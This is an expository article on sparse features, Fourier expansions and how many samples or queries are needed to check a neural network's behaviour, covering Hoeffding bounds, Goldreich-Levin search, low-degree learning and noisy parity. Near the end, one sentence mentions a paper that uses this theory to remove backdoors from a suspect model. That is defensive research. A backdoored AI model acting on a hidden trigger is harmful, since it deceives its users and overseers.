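# Sparse features and the checking of neural networks from few samples

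## What sparsity and checking by samples mean

Sample-based checking of a neural network is an attempt to confirm how a trained network behaves from its outputs on a limited number of inputs. Testing every input is impractical for any network of useful size, because even a network that takes only 100 yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible inputs. Many networks may be simpler than the number of possible inputs implies. A feature is any quantity that a network computes or uses. If a network's behaviour depends on only a few large features, a checker who finds and measures them may have little left to examine. Having few features that matter is called sparsity.

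The idea draws on learning theory, which deals with how much data it takes to identify an unknown function, and on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists greater assurance over the behaviour of AI systems as one benefit that progress in the field could bring.

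Let f be a function that assigns a score f(x) to every input x, and let D be a probability distribution over inputs, such as the requests that users send. Behaviour here means the average of f over D, and a check is a procedure that bounds this average with a stated probability of being wrong. If f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average is the failure rate. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer one time and a harmful one the next, and x then has to include the random choices as well as the prompt. In practice, evaluators often ignore this randomness. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) observes that safety evaluations often draw a single output per prompt, and that the more thorough ones draw on the order of hundreds.

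### Checking by plain sampling

The simplest check is to draw N inputs independently from D and average their scores. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this sample average can stray from the true one. For scores between 0 and 1,

Pr[ |sample average − true average| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²).

An estimate within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, needs about 18,400 samples. An estimate within a tenth of a point needs a hundred times as many, about 1.8 million, because the required number of samples is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. It does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

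A checker who sees no failures can do much better. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N clean samples in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so N samples without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/N with 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 samples. The exact count for a tolerance ε is log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) rounded up, or 2,995 here. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this count as a stopping rule. Three hundred clean outputs from one prompt, many by current standards, are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%.

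If an event never occurs in a sample, we can conclude that its true rate is below a stated tolerance, but not that it is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy* gives the example of an event with a true rate of 0.5%. The probability that it never occurs in 1,000 trials is 0.0067, and when that happens the naive estimate of its rate is exactly zero.

Most real tests turn up some failures, and more test cases are then needed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the usual confidence interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate, n the number of test cases and z a constant set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Suppose the permitted rate is p₀ and the system fails at half that rate. An interval of half-width p₀/2 then requires n = 2z²/p₀, which is about 7,700 cases for p₀ = 0.1%. The tester should expect only about four failures among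 them, so few that the formula is only a rough guide. The paper also notes that developers' existing test cases often do not follow the distribution that the test is supposed to represent.

Developers may also care less about the total failure rate than about new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) seeks an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a failure substantively different from all those seen before. The tester can update this bound after every output, but it too concerns further draws from the same source. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a deliberate or accidental change in the inputs can make failures that were negligible in training far more common.

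### The Fourier expansion

Plain sampling treats the network as a black box and returns one number. To define what makes the network's function simple, we need a way to split the function into parts. The standard tool for n-bit inputs is the Fourier expansion, which O'Donnell (2021) develops in his textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions.

Write each bit as +1 or −1. For a language model, bit i might record whether the i-th sentence of a prompt is present or masked. For every set S of bit positions there is a Fourier character χ_S(x), the product of the bits in S; the character of the empty set is the constant 1. There are 2ⁿ characters, and every real-valued function on these inputs has exactly one expansion

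f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x).

The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) measures how much the character χ_S contributes to f. It equals the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over uniformly random bit strings x. This formula works because the product of two different characters is a nonconstant character, which averages to zero over these inputs.

The AND of two bits makes a small example. Let −1 stand for true, so that f(−1,−1) = −1 and f = +1 on the other three inputs. The average of f is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2, which is the coefficient of the empty set. Averaging f(x)x₁ gives 1/2, averaging f(x)x₂ gives 1/2, and averaging f(x)x₁x₂ gives −1/2. Hence

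AND(x₁, x₂) = 1/2 + x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₁x₂/2.

With both bits at −1 the right-hand side is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1, as it should be.

The expansion is useful for checking because the average of f(x)² over uniform inputs equals the sum of the squares of all the Fourier coefficients (Parseval's identity). A function whose values are only +1 and −1 has f(x)² = 1 everywhere, so its squared coefficients sum to 1. In the AND example, the four squared coefficients are each 1/4. The squared coefficient of a character, called its weight, is therefore that character's share of a total that is always 1.

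If f(x) = −1 marks a failure, the failure rate is (1 − f̂(∅))/2, where ∅ is the empty set. Plain sampling therefore estimates only one of the 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients.

### Why few terms would make checking cheap

The AND of two bits uses all four of the characters available on two bits. But let the same AND sit inside a function of 100 bits that ignores the other 98, and it uses four characters out of 10³⁰. (A function that depends on only a few of its inputs is a junta.) The central argument for sparse checking generalizes this case:

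1. By Parseval's identity, the weights of a ±1-valued function sum to 1.

2. Suppose that a short list of k characters carries nearly all of this weight, say all but ε/2.

3. Each coefficient on the list is an average over random inputs, so the checker can estimate it by sampling, and the same samples serve for every coefficient.

4. Add up the listed characters with their estimated coefficients and call the sum g. The mean squared difference between f and g is the squared estimation errors on the list plus the weight off the list, and enough samples keep this total below ε.

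5. Wherever the sign of g differs from f, the squared difference is at least 1. So the sign of g predicts f correctly on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

Conclusion: the cost of the check follows k, the number of terms, and not 2ⁿ, the number of inputs.

O'Donnell proves this as a theorem about learning. Using Hoeffding's bound in his proof gives a sample count of about (8k/ε)·ln(2k/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of error. For k = 20 characters, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, that is about 107,000 samples, whether the input has 100 bits or 100,000.

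The weak point is that the checker needs the list, which sampling alone does not provide. O'Donnell's theorem assumes that the learner can "somehow" identify it. If the checker knows only that the weight is on characters of degree two or less (the degree is the number of bits in the character), then on 100 bits there are 5,051 candidates, and the same formula gives a requirement of about 49 million samples. Some algorithms search for the large coefficients directly, but they need more than random samples.

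A coefficient is heavy if its absolute value exceeds a threshold θ. The sparsity assumption is that a few heavy coefficients hold nearly all of the weight, and O'Donnell notes that for most functions no small collection does. Having few heavy coefficients is not enough, because Parseval's identity limits every ±1-valued function to at most 1/θ² of them. For example, no such function has more than 100 coefficients with absolute value above 0.1.

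The number of samples that plain sampling needs already does not depend on the number of inputs, but plain sampling estimates only a single average. The function g describes the whole function, so a checker can use it to estimate the failure rate among inputs where bit 7 is −1, or where bits 7 and 12 both are, without drawing new samples. These estimates become less accurate as the condition gets rarer. On a part of the input space with probability q, the mean squared error can be as large as ε/q.

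### Four assumptions under one name

Researchers mean at least four different things when they call a network sparse.

- Few large Fourier coefficients: a short list of characters carries nearly all of the function's weight. Learning theorists rely on this assumption, as do interpretability researchers who explain an output by a few interactions between parts of the input.

- Few active neurons per input, or activation sparsity: only a few neurons have a nonzero output on any one input, though different inputs activate different neurons. It suits explanations that go neuron by neuron, and some learning guarantees for networks assume it.

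- Few active feature directions per input: a feature direction is a direction in the space of a layer's activations whose coefficient stands for one property of the input, such as being written in French. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders, models that rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, rely on this one.

- Few nonzero weights: most of the possible connections between neurons are absent. Researchers who prune networks, or train them with most weights held at zero, rely on it when they trace the surviving connections as a circuit.

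Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, complicates the assumption about feature directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer's activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. A space of m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others. The paper's definition of superposition requires both this overlap and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. Sparsity makes recovery possible because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere.

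What counts as one feature is also open to dispute. *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, an informal post, favors a weaker hypothesis in which each feature occupies a low-dimensional subspace, which may have more than one dimension. The author is tentative about most of the post but more confident about this part. If the hypothesis is right, one feature may show up as several active directions in a dictionary of one-dimensional entries.

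None of the four assumptions implies another. The Fourier coefficients belong to the function, so two networks that compute the same function share them, while the other three properties belong to the particular network. Take a network with one hidden neuron for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, wired so that each neuron responds only to its own input. Each input activates one neuron, and therefore one feature direction if each neuron's axis counts as a feature. The output weights can encode any function, including one that assigns +1 or −1 to each input by coin flip. The coefficients of such a random function have mean 0 and variance 2⁻ⁿ, as an exercise in O'Donnell's book shows, so for large n none of them is likely to be large. The network also has many weights, since every hidden neuron takes all n bits as input.

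By contrast, parity, the product of all n bits, is a single character, as sparse as a Fourier expansion can be. But one way to compute it uses n hidden neurons that count the −1 bits: the first is active when at least one bit is −1, the second when at least two are, and so on. On a random input, half of these neurons are active on average, and each takes every bit as input.

Having few weights does not by itself make a network's activations or its expansion sparse. A layer that copies n bits to n neurons has one connection per neuron, yet about half of its neurons are active on a random input. With a few connections per pair, a network can also divide 40 bits into 20 pairs, take the AND of each pair, and multiply the 20 results. Its expansion is a product of 20 copies of the four-term formula above, so there is no short list of characters to find: all 2⁴⁰ appear, each with a coefficient of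 size 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

A layer can have more active neurons than active features, or fewer, and Shi and colleagues give an example of each. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so a single active feature activates both neurons. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost. If three feature directions instead lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel and every neuron's activation is zero.

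### What the checker sees and what it must find

A checker has sample access if it sees the function's output only on inputs drawn at random, and query access if it can choose the inputs itself. Logs of past user requests give something like sample access, and an interface that accepts any prompt gives query access. Query access is stronger because a checker that can choose inputs can also choose them at random. *Optimization for Machine Learning* (Hazan, 2019) calls query access a value oracle and distinguishes it from a gradient oracle, which also returns the slope of the function at the chosen point. A developer who has a network's weights can usually compute gradients too.

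PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard model of learning from such data. The learner knows that the unknown function f belongs to some class, such as functions of low degree. For every f in the class, the learner must with high probability output a hypothesis h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution. "Probably" allows for unlucky samples, and "approximately" allows for the error ε. O'Donnell works with the uniform distribution on bits. Running time matters as well as the amount of data, because any function can be learned in about 2ⁿ steps.

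Verifying a claim about a function can take far fewer queries than learning the function. Suppose someone claims that f, a function on n bits with values ±1, is a single character, without saying which one. Finding out which one takes n queries, one for each input with exactly one −1 bit, and each answer shows whether that bit is in the character's set. A test by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, which O'Donnell presents, needs only three queries per round. The checker picks two random inputs x and y, multiplies them bit by bit to get z, and accepts if f(x)f(y) = f(z), which always holds when f is a character.

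The proof that other functions fail uses Parseval's identity, by which the squares of the coefficients of f sum to 1. If the test accepts with probability 1 − ε, a short calculation shows that the cubes of the coefficients sum to 1 − 2ε. Because the squares sum to 1, the sum of the cubes cannot exceed the largest coefficient, so some coefficient is at least 1 − 2ε. This means f agrees with that coefficient's character on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs. By the 3/N rule, if the test accepts in all of 300 rounds, which take 900 queries, we can be 95% confident that f is within 1% of some character. Learning which character it is would still take 10,000 queries for an input of 10,000 bits.

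The test depends on query access, because a random sample of long inputs practically never contains a triple in which one input is the product of the other two. Sample access is enough to check a specific hypothesis h named by an untrusted party. The checker compares h with f on N random inputs, and if they agree on all of them, the checker can bound their rate of disagreement at about 3/N. This comparison doesn't require sparsity, but sparsity matters to whoever has to find h, and it keeps h short enough to examine. Interactive proofs for learning, the subject of *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), build on this division between a party that learns and a party that checks.

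### Average error and error on every input

All the bounds so far concern averages, so they allow errors of any size on a small enough set of inputs. An average-case guarantee matches how developers train networks, since training, as Hazan describes it, minimizes average loss over examples. But it may be the wrong standard where a single failure is unacceptable.

Shi and colleagues show the difference in the smallest possible case, where two features share one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. One pushes the activation up by 1, and the other pushes it down by 1. A simple nonlinear decoder reads both correctly when at most one is active. When both are active, they cancel, and the decoder treats both as inactive. With p = 1%, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder still accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. A checker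 who draws 3,000 samples has about a 26% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Under a strict enough assumption, a small random sample can show with high confidence that two functions agree on every input. Suppose the checker knows that f and a proposed h, both with values ±1, have degree at most k, where k is at least 1, so neither has any weight on characters of more than k bits. O'Donnell gives as an exercise the fact that every coefficient of such a function is a whole multiple of 2¹⁻ᵏ. If f and h differ anywhere, then some coefficient differs by at least that much, and Parseval's identity implies that they disagree on at least one input in 4ᵏ. For k = 3 that is one in 64, so agreement on about 190 random samples shows, with 95% confidence, that f and h agree on every input, however many bits the inputs have.

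That argument holds only if the weight on larger characters is exactly zero. For example, the AND of 20 bits, with −1 as true, has more than 99.999% of its weight on the constant term. By the approximate standard it is therefore a one-term function, and a learner could report that the output is always false. That report is wrong only when all 20 bits are true, which is about one input in a million. A checker with sample access would need roughly three million draws for a 95% chance of drawing that input.

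## Learning functions with few large Fourier coefficients

Sparse checking requires a list of the characters that carry nearly all of a function's weight. A checker who can choose inputs can search for these characters with a method that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 for use in cryptography. With only random samples, the checker can instead estimate the coefficient of every character of a few bits, provided that all the large coefficients belong to such characters.

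### The Goldreich-Levin search

The search takes a threshold θ and looks for every character whose coefficient is at least θ in absolute value. Testing all 2ⁿ characters one at a time would take too long, so the algorithm measures them in groups. A group consists of the characters that agree on the first k bits. For k = 2 there are four groups: characters that contain neither bit 1 nor bit 2, only bit 1, only bit 2, or both. A group's weight is the sum of the squared coefficients of its members. In the version that O'Donnell presents, the steps are:

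1. Start with a single group that holds all 2ⁿ characters.

2. Split a group in two, according to whether its characters contain the next bit.

3. Estimate the weight of each half to within θ²/4.

4. Discard a half if its estimated weight is θ²/2 or less.

5. Repeat until every remaining group holds one character, and output those characters.

Step 3 looks impossible at first, since a group can have 2⁹⁹ members. But two queries at a time are enough. Let S be the set of bits, among the first k, that the group's characters contain. Draw two random settings y and y′ of the first k bits and one random setting z of the other bits. Query f on (y, z) and on (y′, z), and compute

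f(y, z) χ_S(y) · f(y′, z) χ_S(y′).

The average of this product over many draws is the group's weight. For a fixed z, averaging f(y, z)χ_S(y) over y cancels every character that does not match S on the first k bits and leaves Σ_T f̂(S ∪ T)χ_T(z), where T runs over sets of later bits. Because y and y′ are independent, the average of the product for that z is the square of this sum. Averaging the square over z gives Σ_T f̂(S ∪ T)², by Parseval's identity.

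The method needs query access because the two queries have to share z. Early in the search, z is almost the whole input, and two random 100-bit inputs practically never agree on their last 99 bits.

Parseval's identity also keeps the number of groups small. A group that contains a coefficient of size at least θ has weight at least θ², so its estimate is at least 3θ²/4 and the group survives. Every surviving group has weight at least θ²/4, even if its estimate was too high by the full margin. The groups do not overlap and the weights of a ±1-valued function sum to 1, so at most 4/θ² groups can survive at once. In each of at most n rounds, the algorithm splits every surviving group in two and estimates the weight of both halves, which takes at most 8n/θ² estimates. For 100 bits and θ = 0.1, there are about 10³⁰ characters, but the algorithm keeps at most 400 groups at once and makes at most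 80,000 estimates. The final list contains every character with a coefficient of size at least θ and none with a coefficient of size below θ/2.

*Lecture 18* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026), a set of notes for an MIT course, describes the same search as a binary tree with pruned branches. This version discards any branch with an estimate below 3θ²/4, which lowers the limit to 2/θ² surviving branches per level.

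By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate accurate to θ²/4 takes a number of query pairs proportional to 1/θ⁴, so halving the threshold θ multiplies that number by 16. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) describes a more efficient version by Bshouty and colleagues that needs on the order of (n/θ²)·log(n/(δθ)) queries for the entire search, where δ is the permitted chance of failure.

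A user also has to choose θ without knowing how large the coefficients are. *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2023) reports running the search on TurboAE, a neural network trained to encode messages so that they survive transmission errors. The experiment used 10 to 800 queries, with ten runs at each setting. With too few queries, the search returned a wrong list for one of the network's three blocks. The paper suggests trying several thresholds and doubling the number of queries at each one until repeated runs give much the same list.

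### From a list to a prediction

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour turned the search into a learning algorithm in the early 1990s. If M characters carry all but ε/4 of the weight of f, their algorithm uses queries to find a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, in time polynomial in M, n and 1/ε.

In the proof, the learner first runs the search with θ² = ε/(4M). Any of the M characters that the search misses has weight below ε/(4M), so the missed ones together have weight below ε/4. Another ε/4 of the weight lies outside the M characters, so the list carries all but ε/2 of the weight. The learner then estimates the listed coefficients and predicts with the sign of the resulting sum, as in the argument for sparse checking above.

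A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. With M = 20 characters and an error of 1%, θ is about 0.011. On 100 bits, a single weight estimate at O'Donnell's accuracy then takes about 40 billion pairs of queries, though O'Donnell designed his proof to be simple, not to minimize queries. The bound of Bshouty and colleagues is roughly ten million queries in total, ignoring a constant factor. If the 20 characters are already known, about 107,000 random samples are enough.

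The function can be only approximately sparse. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if some function with t characters is within mean squared difference ε of f, then a learner with queries can find a ±1-valued hypothesis within 4ε of f, plus any small margin the user chooses. Two ±1-valued functions have a squared difference of 4 wherever they disagree, so the hypothesis is wrong on at most about a fraction ε of inputs.

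### The low-degree algorithm

Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan had already developed a low-degree algorithm that needs no queries. It assumes that all but ε/2 of the Fourier weight is on characters of degree at most k. The learner estimates the coefficients of all these characters from one batch of random samples, without searching for the large ones, and predicts with the sign of the resulting sum. There are on the order of nᵏ such characters, and both the running time and the number of samples are polynomial in nᵏ and 1/ε.

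The resulting hypothesis can be computed as a weighted vote over all the samples, which O'Donnell sets as an exercise. When predicting f(y), a sample's weight depends only on how many of its bits differ from y. A checker that doesn't inspect the coefficients can therefore get accurate predictions without learning which features matter.

Such bounds can overstate the number of samples needed. The figure of 49 million calculated earlier for degree 2 is large because small errors add up over 5,051 estimates. If f takes only the values ±1 and has no nonzero coefficients above degree 3, every coefficient is a multiple of 1/4, so the learner can remove these errors by rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple. Each estimate then only needs to be within 1/8 of the true value, and about 2,000 random samples of a 100-bit function are enough to recover all 166,751 candidate coefficients exactly,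 with 95% confidence.

Rounding fails if the score can take values other than ±1. *Three lectures on Fourier analysis and learning theory* (2024) covers a later algorithm by Eskenazis and Ivanisvili that is nearly the same as the low-degree algorithm. The only addition is an inequality of Bohnenblust and Hille, which limits how much of a bounded low-degree function's weight can lie in many tiny coefficients.

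### Why juntas and shallow decision trees qualify

A junta f that depends on k bits has at most 2ᵏ nonzero Fourier coefficients. If a character contains a bit that f ignores, flipping that bit changes the sign of the character but not the value of f, so the average of their product, which is the coefficient, is zero. Only the 2ᵏ characters made from the k relevant bits can have nonzero coefficients. For example, a function that depends on three bits has at most eight nonzero coefficients, however many other bits the input has.

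A decision tree reads one bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Its depth is the largest number of bits it reads on any input. For a leaf reached after d bits, the function that equals 1 on the inputs leading there and 0 elsewhere is a product of d factors of the form (1 + xᵢ)/2 or (1 − xᵢ)/2. Multiplying out this product gives 2ᵈ characters with coefficients of size 2⁻ᵈ. A tree of depth k has at most 2ᵏ leaves, so its expansion has at most 4ᵏ characters (256 for depth 4), all of degree k or less.

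The coefficients of such a tree are also multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. A search with θ = 2⁻ᵏ therefore finds all the nonzero ones, and Rubinfeld and Peng note that the learner can then reconstruct the function exactly. The learner can draw all the inputs in advance, because they do not depend on earlier answers. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) sketches another algorithm that fixes its inputs in advance. It needs on the order of 4ᵏk²·log²n queries, which grows very slowly with the input length n.

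Trees with few leaves qualify even if some of their paths are long. Each leaf adds at most 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so this sum is at most s for a tree with s leaves. The squares of the coefficients smaller than ε/s in absolute value then add up to at most (ε/s)·s = ε, so the learner can ignore these coefficients.

Learning small decision trees takes much more computation from samples alone. A random input rarely follows a long path through the tree, and O'Donnell uses this to show that, for a tree with s leaves, all but ε of the Fourier weight has degree at most log₂(s/ε). For a tree with 16 leaves on 100 input bits and a final error of 1%, the low-degree algorithm would list every character of up to 11 bits, about 160 trillion in all.

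### An example on 100 bits

Suppose a network gives every 100-bit input a score between −1 and 1. One character, χ_A, has coefficient 0.6 and another, χ_B, has coefficient 0.3. No other coefficient exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. If the checker estimates each coefficient to within 0.05, it can tell the two large ones from the rest, because their estimates will be at least 0.25 and all others will be at most 0.15 in absolute value.

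Each sample contributes f(x)χ_S(x), which lies between −1 and 1. For quantities with this range, Hoeffding's inequality gives a failure probability of at most 2·exp(−Nt²/2) for one character. If K characters are candidates, and all the estimates are to be accurate at once with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples is

N = (2/t²)·ln(2K/δ).

With t = 0.05 and δ = 1%, the results are:

| What the checker knows | Candidates | Samples | Multiplications |
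|---|---|---|---|
| The two characters by name | 2 | about 4,800 | about 9,600 |
| Both have degree at most 3 | 166,751 | about 13,900 | about 2.3 billion |
| Nothing | 2¹⁰⁰ | about 59,700 | about 8 × 10³⁴ |

Each doubling of the number of candidates adds only about 555 samples but doubles the computing time. At a billion multiplications per second, the second row takes about two seconds and the third about 2 × 10¹⁸ years. The 59,700 samples contain enough information to identify both characters, but checking the candidates one by one would take too long.

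With query access, the checker can run the Goldreich-Levin search with θ = 0.3. O'Donnell leaves the extension to scores between −1 and 1 as an exercise; for these scores, the weights sum to at most 1. At most 44 groups remain at each level, and the same pairs of queries can be used for all of them, since only the factor χ_S changes between groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 57,000 pairs per level are enough, or 11.4 million queries for the whole search. That is nearly 200 times the data in the third row of the table, but the computation takes about half a second.

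A checker that has found the heavy coefficients may still not understand the function. The two weights, 0.36 and 0.09, add up to 0.45. If the average of f(x)² is 0.46, the listed characters reproduce the score with a mean squared error of 0.01. But if the network's output is always +1 or −1, the average is 1 and more than half of the weight is on other characters. The best prediction from the list is then χ_A alone, which is right on only 80% of inputs. The checker can test the sparsity assumption by estimating the average of f(x)² from the same samples.

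### Noisy parity and the limits of random samples

Rubinfeld and Peng write that nobody knows an efficient way to find the heavy characters from random samples without trying them all. The standard evidence that this is hard comes from a problem with just one heavy coefficient.

In noisy parity learning, the unknown function is a single character, and each answer has a fixed probability of being flipped. Without noise, each random sample gives a linear equation (modulo 2) about which bits the character contains. For a 100-bit function, about 107 samples determine the character with 99% confidence, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly.

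If 20% of the answers are flipped, the character still agrees with 80% of them, so its coefficient is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the larger coefficient in the example. About 1,650 samples are still enough to identify the character, since every other character agrees with only about half of the answers. But elimination combines equations, so a few wrong ones spoil the result. A learner could pick 100 samples at random and hope that all are correct, which happens about once in five billion attempts. A computer could make that many attempts, but for 1,000 bits the same approach takes about 10⁹⁷. Researchers know faster algorithms, but none that runs in polynomial time.

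Finding the right character is hard because any two different characters agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their sets differ by a single bit. A learner who has found 99% of the right bits therefore gets no sign of being close.

The same fact limits methods that rely on averages. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the statistical query model, in which the learner sees no individual samples but can ask for the average of any yes-or-no property of a labeled example, to within a stated tolerance. Michael Kearns introduced this model because any class that is efficiently learnable in it remains learnable when random noise flips labels. Parities are not efficiently learnable in it because, by Parseval's identity, each average known to within 1% can rule out at most 2,500 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible parities.

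Query access removes the obstacle. The learner can take a random input, flip bit i and compare the two answers. If both are correct, they differ exactly when the character contains bit i. With 20% of answers wrong, both are correct at least 60% of the time, so a majority vote over about 460 random pairs is enough to determine each bit. For 100 bits that makes about 92,000 queries. The pairs need to be random because, as *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) points out, the answers may be wrong on the inputs with exactly one −1 bit, which are the ones used in the noiseless case. The vote can fail once a quarter of the answers are wrong, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1/2. For smaller coefficients the learner needs the Goldreich-Levin search, whose group weights show when a guess is partly right, which the coefficients of individual characters do not.

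Juntas, which are functions of k unknown bits out of n, show a similar gap. Servedio reports that, under an arbitrary input distribution, no known algorithm using only random examples is faster than trying every set of k bits, which takes nᵏ time. With queries, a learner can find the relevant bits by binary search. It starts with two inputs that have different outputs and changes half of the bits in which they differ. It keeps whichever half of the change alters the output and repeats until one bit is left. On 100 bits, finding one relevant bit takes about seven queries.

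*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this gap between random samples and queries to remove backdoors from a suspect model. The paper cites a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can use random samples to learn functions that depend on only log₂n of their n input bits (juntas). But every nonzero Fourier coefficient of such a function is at least 2/n in size, so the Goldreich-Levin search can find them all with a polynomial number of queries.

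An efficient general method for doing this task from samples would also solve noisy parity, which researchers have tried and failed to do for decades. This does not prove that the task is impossible from samples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* similarly points out that a query-free version of a known learner for constant-depth circuits with parity gates would give a much faster algorithm for noisy parity. A checker with only samples therefore needs either a limit on degree or someone else to supply the list, as in the protocols with an untrusted prover.

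### Uniform inputs, bits and averages

All the Fourier results above assume that inputs are uniformly random bits, which real inputs rarely are. Suppose that each of 100 bits is −1 with probability 10% in actual use. More than 99.9% of the inputs then have at most 20 bits equal to −1. Under the uniform distribution, such inputs turn up about once in two billion draws, so a hypothesis could be wrong on all of them and still have an error below one in a billion when measured on uniform inputs.

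Correlated bits cause a different problem. If bits 1 and 2 are equal on every input that occurs in practice, the characters x₁ and x₂ are the same function on those inputs, and x₁x₂ is constant. The coefficients no longer divide the weight into separate shares, and no amount of data from actual use can distinguish x₁ from x₂.

Some learning algorithms, including the binary search for juntas, work for every input distribution, but for richer classes the best known algorithms are much slower when the inputs need not be uniform. With uniform inputs, the low-degree algorithm learns polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates in time n^((log n)^d) for fixed depth d, up to a constant in the exponent, because the degree it needs grows only slowly with n. For arbitrary input distributions, according to Servedio, no known algorithm runs in time 2^o(n) even at depth 3, so none is much faster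 than trying all inputs.

The theorems also require the input to be a string of bits, while networks usually take words or real numbers. The choice of encoding affects which functions count as sparse. If eight bits encode a pixel's brightness from 0 to 255, then "at least 128" depends on only the first bit, but "at least 100" depends on six bits. If the bits record which parts of one prompt are present, as is usual for language models, the coefficients describe how the model responds to deletions from that prompt, not how it responds to other prompts. One can also apply the search to a network's internal quantities, as in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025), if they are functions of a bit string.

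Finally, the learner's error is an average over inputs, even with query access. For example, apart from the constant, all the coefficients of the 20-bit AND from the end of the previous section have size 2⁻¹⁹, or about 0.000002. A Goldreich-Levin search on 100 bits with a threshold that low could need more than 200 trillion weight estimates, each accurate to about one part in a trillion. Random testing needs only the three million draws calculated earlier to find an input where the AND is true.

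## Learning networks with sparse activations or sparse features

The Fourier results above assume a function with a few large coefficients or a low degree. Researchers have found other kinds of sparsity inside trained networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements in which a single input often activates as few as 3% of the neurons in certain layers of a transformer, the architecture of most language models. Several theorems assume sparsity inside the network, in its neurons, features or weights.

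### Few active neurons per input

Awasthi and colleagues study networks with n input bits and one hidden layer of s neurons. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which takes a weighted sum of the bits, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. They assume that no input from the distribution activates more than k of the s neurons. Two constants, W and B, limit the size of the weights and thresholds.

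A network can have sparse activations even when every neuron is useful. The paper's example is the indexing function, which takes an address and a table of stored bits and outputs the bit stored at that address. With a 3-bit address there are eight stored bits, and eight neurons are enough, one for each address. Each neuron gives weight +1 or −1 to each address bit, so that the three bits together contribute 3 at the neuron's own address and at most 1 at any other. It gives weight 1/2 to the bit stored at its own address and has a threshold of 2.5. At its own address, the neuron outputs 1 or 0, depending on the stored bit. At any other address, its sum is at least 1 below the threshold, so it outputs 0.

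At most one neuron is active on any input, but deleting any of the eight makes the output wrong on one input in 16. With a 10-bit address, the network has 1,024 neurons, and deleting one changes the output on only one input in 2,048. A checker would need about 6,100 random inputs for a 95% chance of detecting the deletion.

The indexing function has no short list of heavy coefficients either. With a 10-bit address, its expansion has about a million nonconstant characters, each with a coefficient of size 1/2,048. But each character contains only one stored bit and at most 10 address bits, so its degree is at most 11. More generally, Awasthi and colleagues prove that if few neurons are active on each input, most of the network's Fourier weight under uniformly random inputs is on characters of fairly low degree.

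The proof measures how sensitive the output is to single bits. For a ±1-valued function, the sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped, and for other functions it is a quarter of the sum of the squared changes. Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity for a ±1-valued function, n, because every flip changes it. The argument then runs as follows:

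1. A neuron that is active on a fraction p of inputs rarely switches on or off. On average, at most about p·√(n·log(1/p)) of the n possible flips switch it.

2. At most k neurons are active on any input, so the fractions p of all the neurons add up to at most k, however many neurons there are. A random flip therefore changes the set of active neurons with a probability of at most about k·√(log(s/k)/n).

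3. Flips that leave this set unchanged have a small effect, because the network then acts as a fixed linear function. They add at most k²W²/4 to the average sensitivity.

4. Flips that change the set can change the output by more, but they are rare. The total average sensitivity grows roughly as √n, with a factor of k⁴W²·log(ns), while that of parity grows as n.

5. An argument that the paper attributes to Peres turns this into a bound on how much the output changes when random noise flips each bit with a small probability. Characters of many bits change sign easily under such noise, so a function that barely changes has little weight on them.

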